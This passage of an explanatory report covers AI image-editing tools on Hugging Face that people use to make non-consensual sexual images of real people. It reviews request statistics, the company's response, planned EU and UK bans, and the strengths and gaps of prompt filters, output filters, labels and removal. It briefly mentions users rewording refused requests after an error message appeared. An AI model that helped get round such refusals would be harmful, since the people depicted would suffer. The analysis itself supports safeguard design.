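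Women made up 95% of the people users wanted to undress or sexualise. Only 3.6% of requests involved someone recognisable, so most concerned private individuals or, because some of the uploaded pictures may have been AI-generated, people who don't exist.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound, because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual and tools that do so should attract more sexual requests. It is a reasonable lower bound for openly sexual tools, but not for image editing in general. Someone who wants to remove a background can use Gemini or ChatGPT. Those services refuse requests to undress people (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*), so people with such requests have more reason to try an unfamiliar Space. The error message may also have raised the share, because the study stored nothing that would identify users, and a person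 who reworded one request ten times after seeing the message would count ten times.

The result is best read as evidence about small, unmoderated editing tools. Even if the share were well below 73%, developers of these tools should expect and prepare for requests for sexual images of real people.

### Hugging Face's reply

The company reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of editing tools had adopted, and said it was working on the problem. According to Hassan's letter, the company also said that filtering prompts or scanning results across the whole platform was not technically possible. Hassan asked what it had tried and what had prevented it. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Children, referred the matter to the European Commission, the police reporting service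 Pharos and the media regulator Arcom.

The technical objection has some force, because each Space runs code that its author wrote, and Hugging Face has no single point where it could easily insert a filter for all of them. But Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (NCII means non-consensual intimate imagery), found that 83% of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces used the same framework, Gradio, which usually lets other programs send them requests. They built a system that tests such Spaces automatically and used it to identify several that could undress people.

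Their system tests what a tool can do and doesn't check what each visitor asks for, so it doesn't disprove the company's statement. But Hugging Face could regularly run such tests on popular editing Spaces and require a safeguard in those that fail, without reading anyone's prompts.

### European and British bans

The European Union's planned ban, part of a package of changes to its AI Act, covers AI systems designed to create sexual or intimate content of people without their consent, systems that lack reasonable safeguards against this, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament gave the package its final approval on 16 June 2026, but in July it still needed formal adoption by the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments. The ban was due to take effect on 2 December.

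Stan argues that a ban on "nudify" apps will miss the tools on Hugging Face, which don't have to be apps. This may be too pessimistic, because the requirement for reasonable safeguards is much broader than a ban on apps sold for undressing people. Deciding who must provide the safeguards is harder, because a Space may combine one developer's model with another's code and run on Hugging Face's computers. In April 2026, France's national human rights commission (CNCDH, 2026) recommended that the rules cover all generative AI systems and require effective measures. It also argued that providers should not be able to rely only on their terms of use where adults are concerned.

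Britain has taken a similar direction. In December 2025 the government announced plans to make it an offence to create or supply nudification tools, through the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Some parts of that Act were still not in force in late August, so it isn't certain that such an offence applied by the end of the year. It would fill a gap in the law, because in July 2025, according to Transformer, neither Britain nor the United States had explicitly banned distributing these tools, although sharing the resulting pictures was illegal in both.

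Neither planned ban is aimed at invented adults, who cannot give or withhold consent, so a tool that draws only such characters falls outside the purpose of both. An anime-style nude of a real, recognisable person could still be covered. Sexual drawings of children come under separate laws, which differ between countries.

The EU rule could still affect fictional content indirectly. A small company that has to prevent nudes of real people may find it cheaper to block all nudity than to work out which images show real people. Whether this happens depends on what regulators accept as a reasonable safeguard.

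### What each control can reach

Five common controls act at different points between a request and a viewer.

| Control | What it can reach | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | Requests with sexual wording | Sexual results that nobody requested |
| Output filter | Finished pictures, whatever the prompt | Pictures made on other services or at home |
| Label | Posted pictures, so that viewers and researchers can sort them | The making of the picture and any harm to the person shown |
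| Opt-in viewing | Exposure of people who haven't chosen to see sexual content | The total number made, and any harm to the person shown |
| Removal | Further views or downloads from that site | Copies that people already have |

Prompt filters and output filters give different results in the earlier invented example, where 10,000 prompts produced 475 requested sexual images and 190 unrequested ones. A prompt filter that blocked 90% of the sexual requests would leave 48 requested images and all 190 unrequested ones. An output filter that caught 90% of sexual images would also leave 48 requested images, but only 19 unrequested ones. If the output filter also blocked 2% of harmless pictures by mistake, users would lose 187 harmless pictures.

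A prompt filter acts before the model generates an image, which matters most for requests involving children, and it costs little to run. But when a user asks to edit a photograph, a filter that checks only the text can't tell whether the person pictured is a child.

An ordinary output filter detects nudity and can't tell a real woman from an invented one. Bouchaud and Faddoul propose adding a second test. A program compares the face in the uploaded photograph with the face in the result, and the service blocks the picture only if both conditions hold:

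face similarity ≥ threshold 1, and sexual content score ≥ threshold 2

The comparison would block an undressed version of someone's holiday picture but allow a nude of an invented character with no source photograph. The researchers acknowledge that the face threshold is arbitrary and that nudity detectors miss some degrading pictures of clothed people. The comparison also needs an uploaded photograph, so they suggest a separate check for celebrities. They don't report error rates, or how well the comparison works when the result is a drawing. Because the comparison ignores consent, it would also block adults who want sexual pictures of themselves.

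Labels and opt-in viewing suit pictures of invented adults much better. They protect a visitor who came for landscapes and leave other adults free to look at what they like. The default setting matters because many people never find an optional filter, as happened on Pixiv. An opt-in system protects these people too, by hiding sexual pictures until an adult asks for them, but it depends on accurate labels.

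Hiding a picture of a real person from users who don't want to see it does little to help her, because those who do may include her classmates or colleagues. She needs the service to refuse the request or, failing that, to delete every copy it holds. Sites can also check new uploads against hashes of pictures they have removed, as child protection organisations do with known abuse images. This stops a known picture from returning to a participating site, but it doesn't stop newly generated ones.
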